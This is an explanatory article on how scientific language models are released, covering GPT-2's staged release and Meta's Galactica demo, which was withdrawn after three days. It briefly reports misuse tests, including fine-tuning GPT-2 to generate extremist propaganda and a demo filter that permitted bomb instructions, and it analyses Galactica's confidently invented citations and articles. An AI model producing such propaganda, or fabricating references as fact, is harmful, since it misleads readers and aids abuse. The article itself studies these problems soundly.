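# Releasing Scientific Language Models: Staged Release, Competition and Confident Errors

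## What is a scientific language model, and what does it mean to release one in stages?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A scientific language model is one that its developers trained mainly on scientific material, or tuned and sold for research work such as answering research questions, writing about research or predicting scientific data. Such a model can produce a false statement, an invented reference or a result nobody obtained, in the same assured prose as a true statement. *Hallucination* is the usual name for fluent output that is made up or unsupported. The narrower term *confident scientific error* means a false scientific statement, citation or result given with no sign of doubt.

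Every developer of such a model has to decide who may use it, in what form, and after how much checking. One option is *staged release*, in which the developer makes the model available in steps, by size or by group of users, and leaves time between steps to study the effects. The first well-known example was in 2019, when OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, used this method to release GPT-2, a general text generator not specific to science.

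### How a language model produces text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could follow. The program picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Multiplying the probabilities of the single steps gives the probability of the whole passage:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

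In training, the developer runs existing text through the model and adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside it, also called weights) so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the announcement of GPT-2, describes a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained only to predict the next word on about 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages.

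Truth is not part of that objective and influences it only indirectly, because when thousands of documents repeat a fact, the most likely continuation is usually correct. Errors are more likely where the training data has little text on a subject. Suppose a user asks for the melting point of an obscure compound, and the training data contained many sentences about melting points but hardly any about this compound. The model will have learned the form of the answer very well and the content badly. It may spread its probability over a dozen temperatures, giving none more than 15 per cent, and the program will still pick one. The reader gets a precise number in a fluent sentence, with no sign of how low its probability was. The model can produce false references in the same way, by combining two surnames, a year and a plausible journal, each likely given the preceding text, into a citation for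 a paper that doesn't exist.

GPT-2 showed this weakness plainly. OpenAI reported that it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. About half its samples were reasonable on subjects that the web discusses constantly, such as Brexit, but it could do poorly on highly technical material. Research questions tend to be among those it handles poorly, since they concern things few people have written about. Later models do far better, but they still often guess when they could say "I don't know", partly because of how developers train and score them.

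GPT-2 was also a *base model*, meaning one trained only to continue text. A base model given a question may answer it or may produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. The assistants most people know have been trained further. The developer collects instructions paired with good responses, or has people rank several outputs, and then adjusts the model towards the preferred ones. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) gives OpenAI's InstructGPT as an example of training on human feedback, and Google's LaMDA as a model tuned on annotated data to improve its factual grounding. Solaiman notes that this tuning produces a new model, which is often safer than its base by some measure. The tuned model can decline a dangerous request or output "I don't know". But it still builds each sentence out of probable tokens, and its remaining errors are now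 written in the tone of a helpful expert.

### What makes a model scientific

A scientific language model differs from a general one mostly in its training text. An early and small example is SciBERT (Beltagy, Lo and Cohan, 2019), from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle. It has the same design as BERT, a general model from Google, but was trained on the full text of 1.14 million papers, 82 per cent of them biomedical and the rest from computer science. These papers contained 3.17 billion tokens, about as much text as BERT was trained on. Beltagy, Lo and Cohan also built a new vocabulary from the papers. It shared only 42 per cent of its entries with BERT's, which gives some idea of how much scientific English differs from the English of Wikipedia. Training from scratch took a week on a single eight-core Google AI processor.

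SciBERT's gain over BERT was modest but consistent. After fine-tuning (extra training on a specific task), SciBERT scored 2.11 points higher on average, on a 0–100 scale that penalizes both missed items and false alarms. The tasks included picking disease names out of a sentence and labelling how a chemical acts on a protein. On one dataset for the chemical–protein task, BERT scored 79.14 and SciBERT 83.64. The new vocabulary added only 0.60 points on average, so Beltagy and colleagues suspect that most of the benefit came from training on scientific papers instead of general text.

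SciBERT, however, does not generate text. Models of the BERT type learn by filling in masked words, and researchers then add a small layer that outputs labels. SciBERT's mistakes are therefore wrong labels, which anyone with a labeled test set can count and nobody would mistake for a paragraph from a review article. Its developers released the code and models publicly, as was usual in 2019, and their paper doesn't discuss whether they should. Whether to release a model became a harder question once developers applied next-word prediction to scientific text on a large scale, as Meta did with Galactica, whose public demo it withdrew within three days in 2022.

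### Six levels of access

A developer can separately release or keep a model's weights, the ability to query it, the training data, the code, the paper describing how it all works, and the test results. Solaiman arranges the options for the model as a whole along a six-level gradient, drawing on systems announced between 2018 and 2022. The table follows that gradient and adds what the developer still controls at each level.

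| Level | What outsiders get | What the developer can observe | What the developer can correct or take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with chosen samples (Google's Imagen, DeepMind's Gopher) | Only in-house tests | Everything |
| Gradual or staged | Part now, more later (GPT-2) | How people use the parts already out | The stages still to come |
| Hosted | A web page or chat window running on the developer's servers (Midjourney, ChatGPT) | What users type and what comes back | The filters, the model behind the page, a user's access, the whole service |
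| Cloud or API (a connection for other programs) | Queries from one's own software, sometimes fine-tuning (the original GPT-3) | Each account's activity | The same, plus limits on how fast an account can query |
| Downloadable | The weights, to run on one's own machines (Meta's OPT-175B) | Very little | Future versions only |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation (BLOOM, GPT-J) | Very little | Future versions only |

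The most important step in a staged release is the move from API access to *open weights*, when the developer releases the trained parameters for download. The developer cannot recall the weights afterwards, and users can remove content filters and other safety controls from their copies. For a scientific model, this step also affects how errors are corrected. If chemists discover that a hosted model gives a wrong figure for a toxic dose, the developer can change the model or block the question for everyone at once, but a laboratory that downloaded the model keeps the wrong figure until somebody there replaces the file. However, people with the weights can examine a model much more closely than people with a chat window, and they may well find the wrong figure sooner.

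A developer decides separately whether to open access to everyone, and can combine either choice with hosting, an API or a download. Under *vetted access*, only people or organisations the developer has checked and approved may use the model. Some of the most capable scientific models of 2026 work this way. Vetting is reliable only while the model stays on the developer's servers. Solaiman points out that approved users can share passwords or screens, or pass on the file.

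Staged release differs from the other five of the six because it is a timetable rather than a kind of access. A developer can stage a release by moving along the gradient from hosted to downloadable. Stability AI tried this in 2022 with its image generator, Stable Diffusion, starting with a hosted version before releasing the weights. The weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release began, which left the company little time to learn from that stage.

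Before any of these steps, the developer does *pre-release testing*, checking the model's reliability and dangers while outsiders still have no access. Developers now commonly report these tests, and the safeguards they applied, in a *system card*. Solaiman's examples include one for OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2. GPT-2 had a shorter forerunner, a model card, and much of its testing happened in public.

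### GPT-2 from February to November 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 and published only the smallest of its four versions, with 124 million parameters. It kept back the larger models, the training data and the training code. The announcement gave the reason as possible malicious use: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse on social media, spam and phishing. It contained no schedule for the bigger versions, just a promise to discuss the strategy again in six months. OpenAI began calling the approach "staged release" in May, when it published the version with 355 million parameters. The 774 million version followed in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. (OpenAI at first gave the smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, so older articles carry different numbers.)

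OpenAI released all four versions as downloads, so it could not take any of them back. After each release, it controlled only the larger versions it had not yet released.

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, report that OpenAI signed up four research partners during the nine months. Cornell University studied how far readers believed the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism tested what extremists could do with the model. The University of Oregon worked on measuring bias, and the University of Texas at Austin on the statistical detection of machine-written text. Partners could use the model only for approved, non-commercial research, had to report every four weeks, and had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety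 grounds.

OpenAI used the Cornell results in deciding whether to release the full model. Readers gave the 355 million parameter version a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774 million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI wrote in November that this small last increase made it more inclined to release the full model. That is reasonable, but it always compares a new model with what is already public, so each release makes the next one easier to justify. The Middlebury group found that the feared misuse was feasible. It fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material and got usable synthetic propaganda for all four ideologies.

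OpenAI built a detector that recognised the full model's output about 95 per cent of the time, but at that accuracy most flags can be wrong when few posts are machine-written. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts are machine-written and the detector is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds. It catches 95 of the 100 but also flags 495 posts by people, so about five flags in six are wrong. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need to be right at least 99.9 per cent of the time. People could also evade detection with little effort by fine-tuning the model. In an earlier test with a simpler detector, accuracy dropped to 76 per cent after fine-tuning on Amazon reviews.

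OpenAI's staff also watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. They saw some discussion of misusing GPT-2, but it had declined by mid-May. The people involved showed little understanding of the technology, and OpenAI attributed their interest to press coverage of its announcement. Nobody seemed to be writing code. OpenAI summarized its findings in the final report as "minimal evidence of misuse so far".

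Forum monitoring can find amateurs and would-be spammers, but it can't find a state agency. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge this and add that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. The monitoring also covered a period before OpenAI had published the full model. So the finding supports the view that low-skilled people did not rush to abuse the smaller versions, which is relevant because these were the people OpenAI thought staging could affect. It doesn't show that staging was the reason, since they might have done just as little if OpenAI had released the full model in February.

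### Outsiders who built their own

Staged release gains time only if others can't quickly build an equivalent model. The day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Jeremy Howard (2019) estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that renting 80 graphics processors for a month would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. Howard expected that another organisation would need at least a couple of months to reproduce the model.

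By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. That month two students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, publicly released a replica of the 1.5-billion-parameter version, about three months before OpenAI released the original. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being difficult to replicate, and offered their own as proof that they weren't. Because OpenAI had withheld its training data, they had to build an open substitute, OpenWebText. People were still downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

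Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, also made a replica and announced that he would publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. The two cases show that staged release depended on goodwill, since Leahy's restraint made no practical difference once the Brown group had decided to publish.

OpenAI's February announcement had acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work. It claimed only that the strategy would limit how many did so at first and leave time for discussion. By November other developers had published larger models than GPT-2, and OpenAI completed the last stage mainly to give the field one full example of staged release. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy once a description and the smaller versions were public. The cost of copying has since fallen sharply. In May 2024 the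 programmer Simon Willison (2024) linked to instructions for training the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for $20.

Some developers did follow OpenAI's lead, however. The Allen Institute and the University of Washington staged the release of GROVER, a model that generates news articles. Hugging Face held back some of its internal models, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a small version of its text generator. OpenAI's delay prevented copies for perhaps six months, but it was more successful as an example to other laboratories, at least in 2019.

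### Was the danger overstated?

Howard reported that academics in language processing were largely negative at the time, holding that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was keeping it secret for publicity. One commentary, which Zeus News carried, mocked a "puffy press release" after which the world "promptly lost its mind". The Next Web suggested a dull headline about OpenAI improving a text generator, which it thought fit the facts, and pointed out that OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under embargo so that their stories all appeared together. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell found the "too dangerous to release" headline overwrought, but also called the model's text astoundingly humanlike.

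A more practical objection was that a required budget of $100,000 would stop most people trying to defend against a disinformation campaign, but not a foreign government running one. Howard took this seriously, as did critics who complained that outsiders cannot properly evaluate a model they don't have. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) includes the critics' argument, along with the worry that staging delays benefits as well as harms. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* called for full release. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, disputed both the idea that access is good in itself and the popular comparison with Photoshop, which had also made fakery easier.

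OpenAI mostly answered that it had never claimed certainty. It had called the decision an experiment and written that it was "not sure that it is the right decision". It could also point to evidence that the text was persuasive. In one Cornell test, 72 per cent of a group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked the better samples for that test, so it is better evidence of what a propagandist could do with GPT-2 than of what the model could do unsupervised.

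The critics seem to have been right about GPT-2 itself. No wave of abuse appeared, and far stronger models are now ordinary consumer products. Howard's view that it was still worth showing the public what was coming and giving people some warning also looks right in hindsight. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, later concluded from how hard the risks had been to forecast that using imagined future risks to justify present policy is a big problem (quoted in Willison, 2024). He still stands by the 2019 recommendation that governments monitor AI more systematically.

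### Misuse, not error

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages because it feared that malicious people would misuse convincing text, rather than because it worried about readers believing false text. It wrote in November 2019 that misuse would become more likely if outputs became "more reliable and coherent". By that standard, a model that gets its facts wrong is safer than one that gets them right. But factual errors make a scientific model less safe, because the errors themselves do the harm, even when nobody intends any, and watching forums for bad actors won't reveal it.

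OpenAI had tested GPT-2 on question answering before the February announcement, as one measure of its ability, and described its scores on such tasks as far from the best of the time. But none of the studies that OpenAI and its partners reported from the staged release measured how often GPT-2's statements were true. Solaiman and colleagues mention science only in passing, listing SciBERT's use in analysing biomedical literature among the benefits of language models. They also caution that a medical question-answering system built on GPT-2 was a proof of concept, not a product.

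One result from the partnerships bears on factual error. In a follow-up study, the Cornell researchers Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain broke credibility down into clarity, accuracy and believability, and found that believability counted for more than accuracy. Many participants who noticed inaccuracies or missing sources explained them away and justified their score by the story's plausibility. These were lay readers of news, and scientists reading in their own field may be harder to fool. Still, if readers excuse even the mistakes they notice, a developer can't rely on them to catch the rest.

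### The norms on offer by 2022

OpenAI's final report on GPT-2 recommended that the field find ways to weigh the benefits of publication against the risks, involve outside researchers in testing, and have laboratories talk to each other before they publish. It suggested, for instance, vetting researchers once and then giving them access to several models on the same terms. OpenAI also joined a project on publication norms at the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil-society body.

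Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models went further in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). (A foundation model is a large general model that others adapt to many uses.) The group wanted outside audits during a staged release, but it did not want the developer to choose the auditors. A developer can favour friends, and auditors may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. OpenAI's agreement with its partners, which gave it the right to review manuscripts, offers some reason for this worry. The group proposed that a neutral "staged release board" or federal auditors decide who gets early access. It still believed that the benefits of release outweighed the harm from people who could misuse a released model but could not build one, because even all the developers together are too few and too alike to think of every test.

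Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, turned the idea into a procedure. They split a release decision into what to release, to whom, when and how, and wanted each stage to depend on having had enough time to analyze the last one and on passing some safety standard. A researcher would send a short proposal to a review board that included the developer. At least three members would review it, and the board would recommend approval, rejection or deferral. The developer would make the final decision and could overrule the board, with no consequence except that the public would know.

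The companies had few shared release practices to build on. In May 2022, by the same account, Meta, EleutherAI and the BigScience project favoured broadly open release, OpenAI offered the public an API, and Google and DeepMind had published only papers about their largest models. According to Solaiman's survey of release methods, limited or closed access became more common for language models after GPT-2, especially among large companies with powerful systems. Models under about six billion parameters mostly remained relatively open.

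None of the proposals was binding. The Stanford group had written in 2021 that norms for developing and deploying these models were not yet well established, even as recommendations. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, a report on propaganda published in January 2023, still described release norms as "in flux". It listed staged release and safety review before publication as things that norms could include, and warned that restrictive norms might concentrate know-how in a few hands. The same year, Solaiman found no standards body and no obvious organisation to convene one. A company could release a model to the public without anyone's permission. Even a working review board would not have covered such a release, because Liang and colleagues had limited their proposal to research access and excluded deployment to ordinary users.

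## Why did Meta open Galactica to everyone and withdraw the demo within three days?

On 15 November 2022, Meta released Galactica, a language model for science. Anyone could download the weights, in five sizes, or try the model in an online demo. OpenAI had taken nine months to publish the four sizes of GPT-2, but Meta released everything at once. Two days later it switched off the demo and left the weights online. The people who built Galactica have since explained that they were a small team who wanted to see what scientists would ask and hoped to get ahead of OpenAI, but they have said less about why the demo came down.

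### A model in place of a search engine

Galactica came from Papers with Code, a group Meta had bought in 2019, whose website matches machine learning papers with their code and benchmark scores. In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) start from the complaint that nobody can keep up with the scientific literature. In May 2022, researchers submitted an average of 516 papers a day to a single preprint server. Search engines can find some of those papers, but they don't organise the contents. They send readers to sources like Wikipedia or the protein database UniProt, which people organise by hand.

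Taylor and colleagues hoped that a language model could do this work. It would write literature reviews, encyclopedia articles and lecture notes on request, and it might connect findings from papers that no single person would read together. They expected such models to become the next way people access scientific knowledge. They also used Galactica to help write their own paper, including its abstract and conclusion, and to suggest citations they had missed.

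The largest version had 120 billion parameters, a size chosen so that it would run on a single server of Nvidia A100 processors. The training corpus held 106 billion tokens, about 33 times as much text as SciBERT's. Some 48 million papers supplied 83 per cent of it. The rest was mostly computer code, reference works and databases, with about 1 per cent from a filtered crawl of the web. The corpus was small for a large language model in 2022, so the team trained the model on it a little over four times. Other developers used far more web text, with far less checking, and Taylor and colleagues wanted to know whether a deliberately selected corpus could do as well.

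They also marked up the text in ways that a general model's developers would not have. Wherever a paper cited another, they put the cited work's title and first author between an opening and a closing token. A user could then end a sentence with the opening token and get a reference back. The team had also tried code numbers in place of titles. Titles gave more accurate citations, but the smaller models hallucinated more with them because a title is ordinary text.

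Another pair of tokens enclosed step-by-step working. The team added about 21,500 worked problems to the corpus, with the steps between these tokens and the answer after them. When prompted with the opening token, the model wrote out its working before answering, which raised the largest version's average on a set of multiple-choice mathematics exams from 35.8 to 41.3 per cent. Chemical formulas and protein sequences, which the model read one character at a time, also had their own tokens.

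Galactica was supposed to replace search, but it answered questions from its weights alone, without looking anything up in the 48 million papers. Taylor and colleagues knew that a model could instead retrieve relevant documents and write from them. They called the case for retrieval strong but left it for later because they wanted to see how well the model could do without it.

### The paper's scores and the website's promises

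Meta advertised that Galactica could "summarize academic literature, solve math problems, generate Wiki articles, write scientific code" and annotate molecules and proteins (VentureBeat, 2023). The paper reported good results on some of these tasks. Given the names of 434 well-known equations, the largest version wrote 68.2 per cent of them correctly, compared with 49.0 per cent for the version of GPT-3 available at the time. It scored 77.6 per cent on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, against a previous best of 72.2. Its knowledge was patchy, though. It got 83.5 per cent of the mathematical equations right but 36.4 per cent of those from economics, and it correctly predicted the products of 43.1 per cent of chemical reactions.

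Citation was the ability closest to what the team hoped Galactica would do, and they tested it in three ways. In two tests, the prompt named a concept and the model had to name the paper that introduced it. In the third, the team took passages from papers they had kept out of training, cut each one off just before a reference, and checked whether the model produced the original reference. They compared Galactica with a keyword index and a "dense" retriever, which turns texts into lists of numbers and finds the papers whose numbers are closest to the query's.

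| What the model had to name | Cases | Galactica, 120 billion parameters | Keyword index | Dense retriever tuned for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The paper that introduced a machine learning method or dataset | 644 | 51.9% | 30.9% | 27.6% |
| The paper that introduced a concept from another field | 110 | 69.1% | 17.3% | 11.8% |
| The reference given at a certain point in a real paper | 1,869 | 36.6% | 5.3% | 8.2% |

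Galactica easily won all three comparisons, but it failed to give the expected reference in 63.4 per cent of the in-context cases, which most closely resemble helping somebody write a paper. Several papers may suit the same sentence, so some of the answers counted as wrong were probably real, usable references.

But the score also counts a real paper that the authors didn't cite and a paper that doesn't exist as the same error, and for a scientist these are very different failures. A bad search result is still a real document, and a scientist can usually see at a glance that it's off topic. A generated title is nearly always on topic, because the model wrote it to fit the sentence. Galactica could therefore be more accurate than search and still be harder to use safely.

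The team also tested Galactica on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on health, law, finance and other subjects, written so that a popular misconception suggests a wrong answer. They used a multiple-choice version in which only one answer is true. The largest Galactica model scored 26 per cent, compared with 21 for OPT, Meta's general model, and 19 for the open model BLOOM. Taylor and colleagues admitted that 26 per cent was still low, and concluded that poor training data could not be the only reason language models do badly on the test. TruthfulQA measures resistance to common myths more than knowledge of research, so the score can't be used to estimate how often Galactica would be wrong about proteins. But it is evidence against the idea that training a model mostly on good sources makes it truthful.

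One of the chemistry tests comes closer to measuring confident scientific error. The model received a compound's structure as a line of text and had to produce its systematic name. Across 17,052 compounds, the largest version got 39.2 per cent right. Another 9.2 per cent of its names broke the naming rules, an error software can detect. The remaining names, about half of the total, were properly formed but described the wrong molecule.

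The paper's main tests scored short answers, which are easy to mark. None of them checked whether a whole generated article or literature review was true, although Meta promised those outputs on the launch page and visitors to the demo mostly asked for them.

The paper was more open about the model's limits than the website was. Taylor and colleagues wrote that users need assurance that a model's statements are correct, and that building a layer to check them was "critical for production applications". They also said the citation feature still favoured popular papers and probably needed more work before production use. The model card, now on Hugging Face's *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)* page, warns that the model often hallucinates, especially on less cited subjects, and that training on good academic text does not prevent this. A free demo may not count as "production", but a page that offers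 to write an encyclopedia article looks much like a finished service to a visitor.

### 15 to 17 November 2022

Meta encouraged everyone to try the demo, according to the *MIT Technology Review* report excerpted in Slashdot's *Meta's Latest Large Language Model Survived Only Three Days Online*. Users posted their results on Twitter the same day, and some were pleased with them. Many others tried to get nonsense from Galactica and easily succeeded. Schwartz (2022), in *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days*, collected outputs stating that land squids exist and that 29 is the highest prime number. According to the blog AI Weirdness, when asked for a citation for the first proven demonstration of room-temperature fusion, which nobody has ever demonstrated, Galactica cited a history of the laser from 1939. The book doesn't exist, and lasers hadn't been invented by then.

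Tests by specialists were more worrying because they found errors that other people would have had more trouble noticing. Michael Black, a director of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, tried subjects he knew and found the output wrong or biased every time, though it sounded authoritative. Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It's Broken and Terrible* describes references that credited real researchers with papers they had never written. The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022) reported an estimate by the AI critic Gary Marcus that 85 per cent of a generated encyclopedia article about him was false. Two academics writing in The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* asked Galactica to explain concepts from their own fields, and it used the right vocabulary but mixed up the details of related algorithms.

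These examples show that false output was easy to get, both for experts asking sensible questions and for people making joke requests. But critics chose them, so they can't be used to estimate how often the demo was wrong, and nobody seems to have measured that on a fair sample of requests.

Galactica wrote articles about things that don't exist partly because it was a base model, which continues a text with whatever is likely to come next. Given a heading and the start of an encyclopedia entry, it would most likely write the rest of the entry, whether or not the subject existed, because encyclopedia articles very rarely break off to say that their subject isn't real. Nobody had yet trained it to object to a false premise. Ross Taylor, who led the project, later complained that many people had been malicious with prompts in article format. Some surely were, but writing articles from a title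 was one of the advertised uses.

The demo's settings made the references worse. Lambert, in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*, got this detail from Taylor in a conversation held after Meta had released its Llama 3 models. For the demo, the team had raised the *temperature* to 0.7 to get better prose, at the expense of accurate citations. Temperature, written *T*, controls how often the program picks something other than the most probable token. It turns each original probability $p_i$ into

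$$p_i(T)=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose the first word of the right title has a probability of 60 per cent and four wrong words have 10 per cent each. As the temperature *T* approaches zero, the program always picks the most probable word, so it starts the right title every time. At 0.7, it does so about 76 per cent of the time, and otherwise it starts a wrong title and continues fluently. This variety makes an essay less dull, but it doesn't help with a reference.

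Taylor blames the invented references more on the implementation than on the method. The setting must have made the citations worse, and they were probably less reliable in the demo than the paper's scores suggest. But even at those scores, many references could be wrong, and better settings would not have prevented the false articles.

The demo did have a filter for offensive content, but it drew criticism too. According to Vice, the computer scientist Willie Agnew got no results for "queer theory", "racism" or "AIDS". The message that users saw, quoted in Computing's *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch*, reminded them that this was a scientific language model, although AIDS is a scientific subject. Schwartz found that the filter blocked naked mole rats but allowed simple instructions for a fertiliser bomb. Taylor told Lambert that the filter had caused its own backlash,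 because a word that is offensive in one context may be harmless in another.

Meta took the demo down early on Thursday 17 November. Papers with Code thanked people for their feedback and wrote that it had "paused the demo for now", but gave no reason. Most reports say Galactica lasted three days. The newsletter article *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident* says two, which is more accurate for the time between launch and withdrawal.

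### The weights stayed online

The same announcement said the models were still available to researchers. Schwartz took this to mean that people had to ask for them. Later that month, The Conversation said anyone could still use the code, and Lambert said in the interview that people could still set up their own demos. The model card supports the more open reading. It names researchers as the main intended users, and a copy of the 120-billion-parameter version on Hugging Face was downloaded 701 times in the month before the page was captured.

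Galactica's licence, CC BY-NC 4.0, allows copying and adaptation for non-commercial purposes. Taylor and colleagues had written that they were open-sourcing the model, but "open source" usually implies that businesses may use it too. The licence bars companies from selling a Galactica writing assistant, but it doesn't make the output accurate and would hardly deter someone who wanted to mass-produce fake papers.

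Meta had therefore withdrawn the demo, which it could control, while leaving the weights available, even though it could not control their use. This choice would make sense if Meta was worried about casual visitors who might believe what they read, because few of them would ever install a language model. It would also make sense if Meta was worried about its reputation, since people were sharing screenshots of the demo. It would have been a strange choice if Meta's main fear had been deliberate fraud, since a fraudster with modest skills could use the weights.

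### How the builders explain the launch

Taylor gave his first detailed account in November 2023, in a comment that Willison (2023) reproduced. He wrote that eight people had built Galactica, about a tenth as many as worked on comparable models elsewhere. They were overstretched and "lost situational awareness", so they released a demo of a base model "without checks". He said they had foreseen the likely criticisms but overlooked the obvious because of the workload.

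Taylor's phrase "without checks" presumably means that nobody had checked the demo as the public would use it, with its filter, its raised temperature and strangers typing whatever they liked. The model itself had been tested, and the paper has long sections on its accuracy, bias and toxicity. The demo page carried four disclaimers about hallucination, and the team had assumed in good faith that people would accept a model whose flaws were shown openly.

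He also said the team opened the demo to learn what scientists would actually ask a language model, because it could use real requests to train the model to follow instructions. His co-author Thomas Scialom explained in SuperDataScience's *SDS 713* (2023) that such requests were hard to get because people struggle to invent a varied set, let alone a thousand or a million of them. He thought OpenAI might have collected some of its examples from its API customers.

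The team needed users in order to tune the model, but it couldn't sensibly invite them until the model was tuned. An open demo was one way to solve this, though probably not the best. According to Taylor, journalists queried the model outside its domain, which spoils the data. A few hundred scientists with vetted access would have sent more useful requests and fewer off-topic ones, such as those about land squids.

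In the later conversation with Lambert, Taylor gave a reason that the 2023 comment had left out, which was competition with OpenAI. He said the team could have let OpenAI go first and followed with an open version, but "we didn't want to be second; we wanted to be first". He compared his eight people with perhaps 200 at OpenAI, whose whole business was language models, and called his own team "kind of deluded". The team was looking for ways to move as fast as possible. They knew that a demo might be premature and that the public might not be ready for one, particularly from Meta, but they thought it would quickly bring in a lot of information and help them catch up.

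This is direct evidence, from the person who led the project, that competition hurried the launch, even before ChatGPT appeared two weeks after Galactica. It should be treated with some caution, because Taylor was speaking well over a year later, when everybody had learned to see those months as a race with OpenAI. The pressure also did not come from the top of the company. Language models were not a priority at Meta then, according to Taylor, and management had earlier stopped Papers with Code from hosting other people's models because of the legal risk. The ambition seems to have been the team's own. The paper's acknowledgements mention the support of Joelle Pineau, a leader of Meta's AI research, and two colleagues, but it is not clear who approved the public demo.

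Taylor's two accounts also differ in tone. In 2023, Taylor described the demo as an oversight by tired people, but later told Lambert it was "a risk we decided to take", one that could have succeeded if events had gone differently. The accounts can both be true, since a team may decide to take a risk and then, in the rush, fail to examine it closely. But only the 2023 account suggests that a few more staff or a few more weeks would have changed the decision.

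Pineau told VentureBeat a rather different story for the anniversary. She said Galactica was "absolutely a research project" with a low-key release, in which Meta put the model on GitHub and a researcher tweeted about it. People got excited, began to expect a product and imagined using it to write their papers, which she said was never the intent. She said Meta had "probably misjudged" those expectations and had not published a guide to responsible use, which it has since learned to do.

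Her colleagues' recollections don't fit well with this. Taylor told Lambert that the team had planned product integrations from the start, and had an agreement with Overleaf, a website where scientists write papers together, to provide a "co-pilot for writing papers". Scialom said that the launch page had overclaimed a little by stating that the model could write a paper, and that he could see why scientists objected. The public seems to have believed Galactica's web page rather than misread the model. Pineau's claim that it hallucinated less than other models is better supported, at least if TruthfulQA is a guide, though the margin there was small.

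The builders also disagree about whether more training would have saved the demo. Scialom thought Galactica would have worked very well after instruction tuning, and that the mistake was to present an untuned model as something that answers questions. Taylor doubted that a better model would have helped at all. He argued that Meta still had a poor reputation after the 2016 American election, and that the breakthrough was always going to come from a company with a better one.

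Meta had dissolved its Responsible Innovation team earlier that year, and two writers in The Conversation thought the team might have prevented this misstep. They may be right, but nothing in the builders' accounts indicates that such a team would have reviewed a research demo.

### Why the demo came down

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, blamed the critics for the withdrawal. When the demo went offline, he tweeted that it was no longer possible to "have some fun by casually misusing it", and added "Happy?" He also shared a post telling Marcus that people like him had abused and misrepresented the model and got a useful demo removed. *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism of the work* (2022), a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, argued that Meta had made the decision and that outsiders are allowed to criticise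 what a company publishes.

Pineau said Meta withdrew the demo to make sure that people "were not misled into using it". Scialom blamed the noise on Twitter, which came partly from people who already disliked large language models and partly from scientists who thought them dangerous for science. A few months later, LeCun said that people "threw vitriol at our face" and told Meta it would destroy the fabric of society. Taylor remembered the episode as traumatising.

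Taylor has also hinted at other reasons. He told Lambert that he wasn't sure he could talk about how the demo came down, and that people would be astonished if they knew the true reasons. He may have meant something important or only office politics. Until someone explains, the fairest account is that public criticism prompted the withdrawal and that the discussion inside Meta remains unknown. Saying that Meta found errors and acted on them is certainly too simple, because it had published evidence of those errors in its own paper two days earlier.

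The withdrawal also ended work that might have made Galactica more reliable. In July 2024 Scialom said on the Latent Space podcast that the team had been building Galactica Instruct, a version tuned to follow requests. Inside Overleaf, it could find a paper on a given subject and insert the reference, or swap two columns in a table. He had tested it and thought it worked very well. Because of the backlash, Meta never released it to the public.

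### From Galactica to Llama

Meta released its next large language model, the general-purpose Llama, on 24 February 2023. This time researchers had to fill in a form to get the weights. When asked why, LeCun said that the last time Meta made a model available to everyone, people responded with the vitriol already quoted. He didn't mention hallucination or any particular misuse. By his account, the form was meant to protect Meta from another public row.

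Meta vetted applicants for Llama, but those it approved received a file they could pass on. About a week after the release, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. People could then get Llama without applying, much as anyone could use Galactica when Meta first released it.

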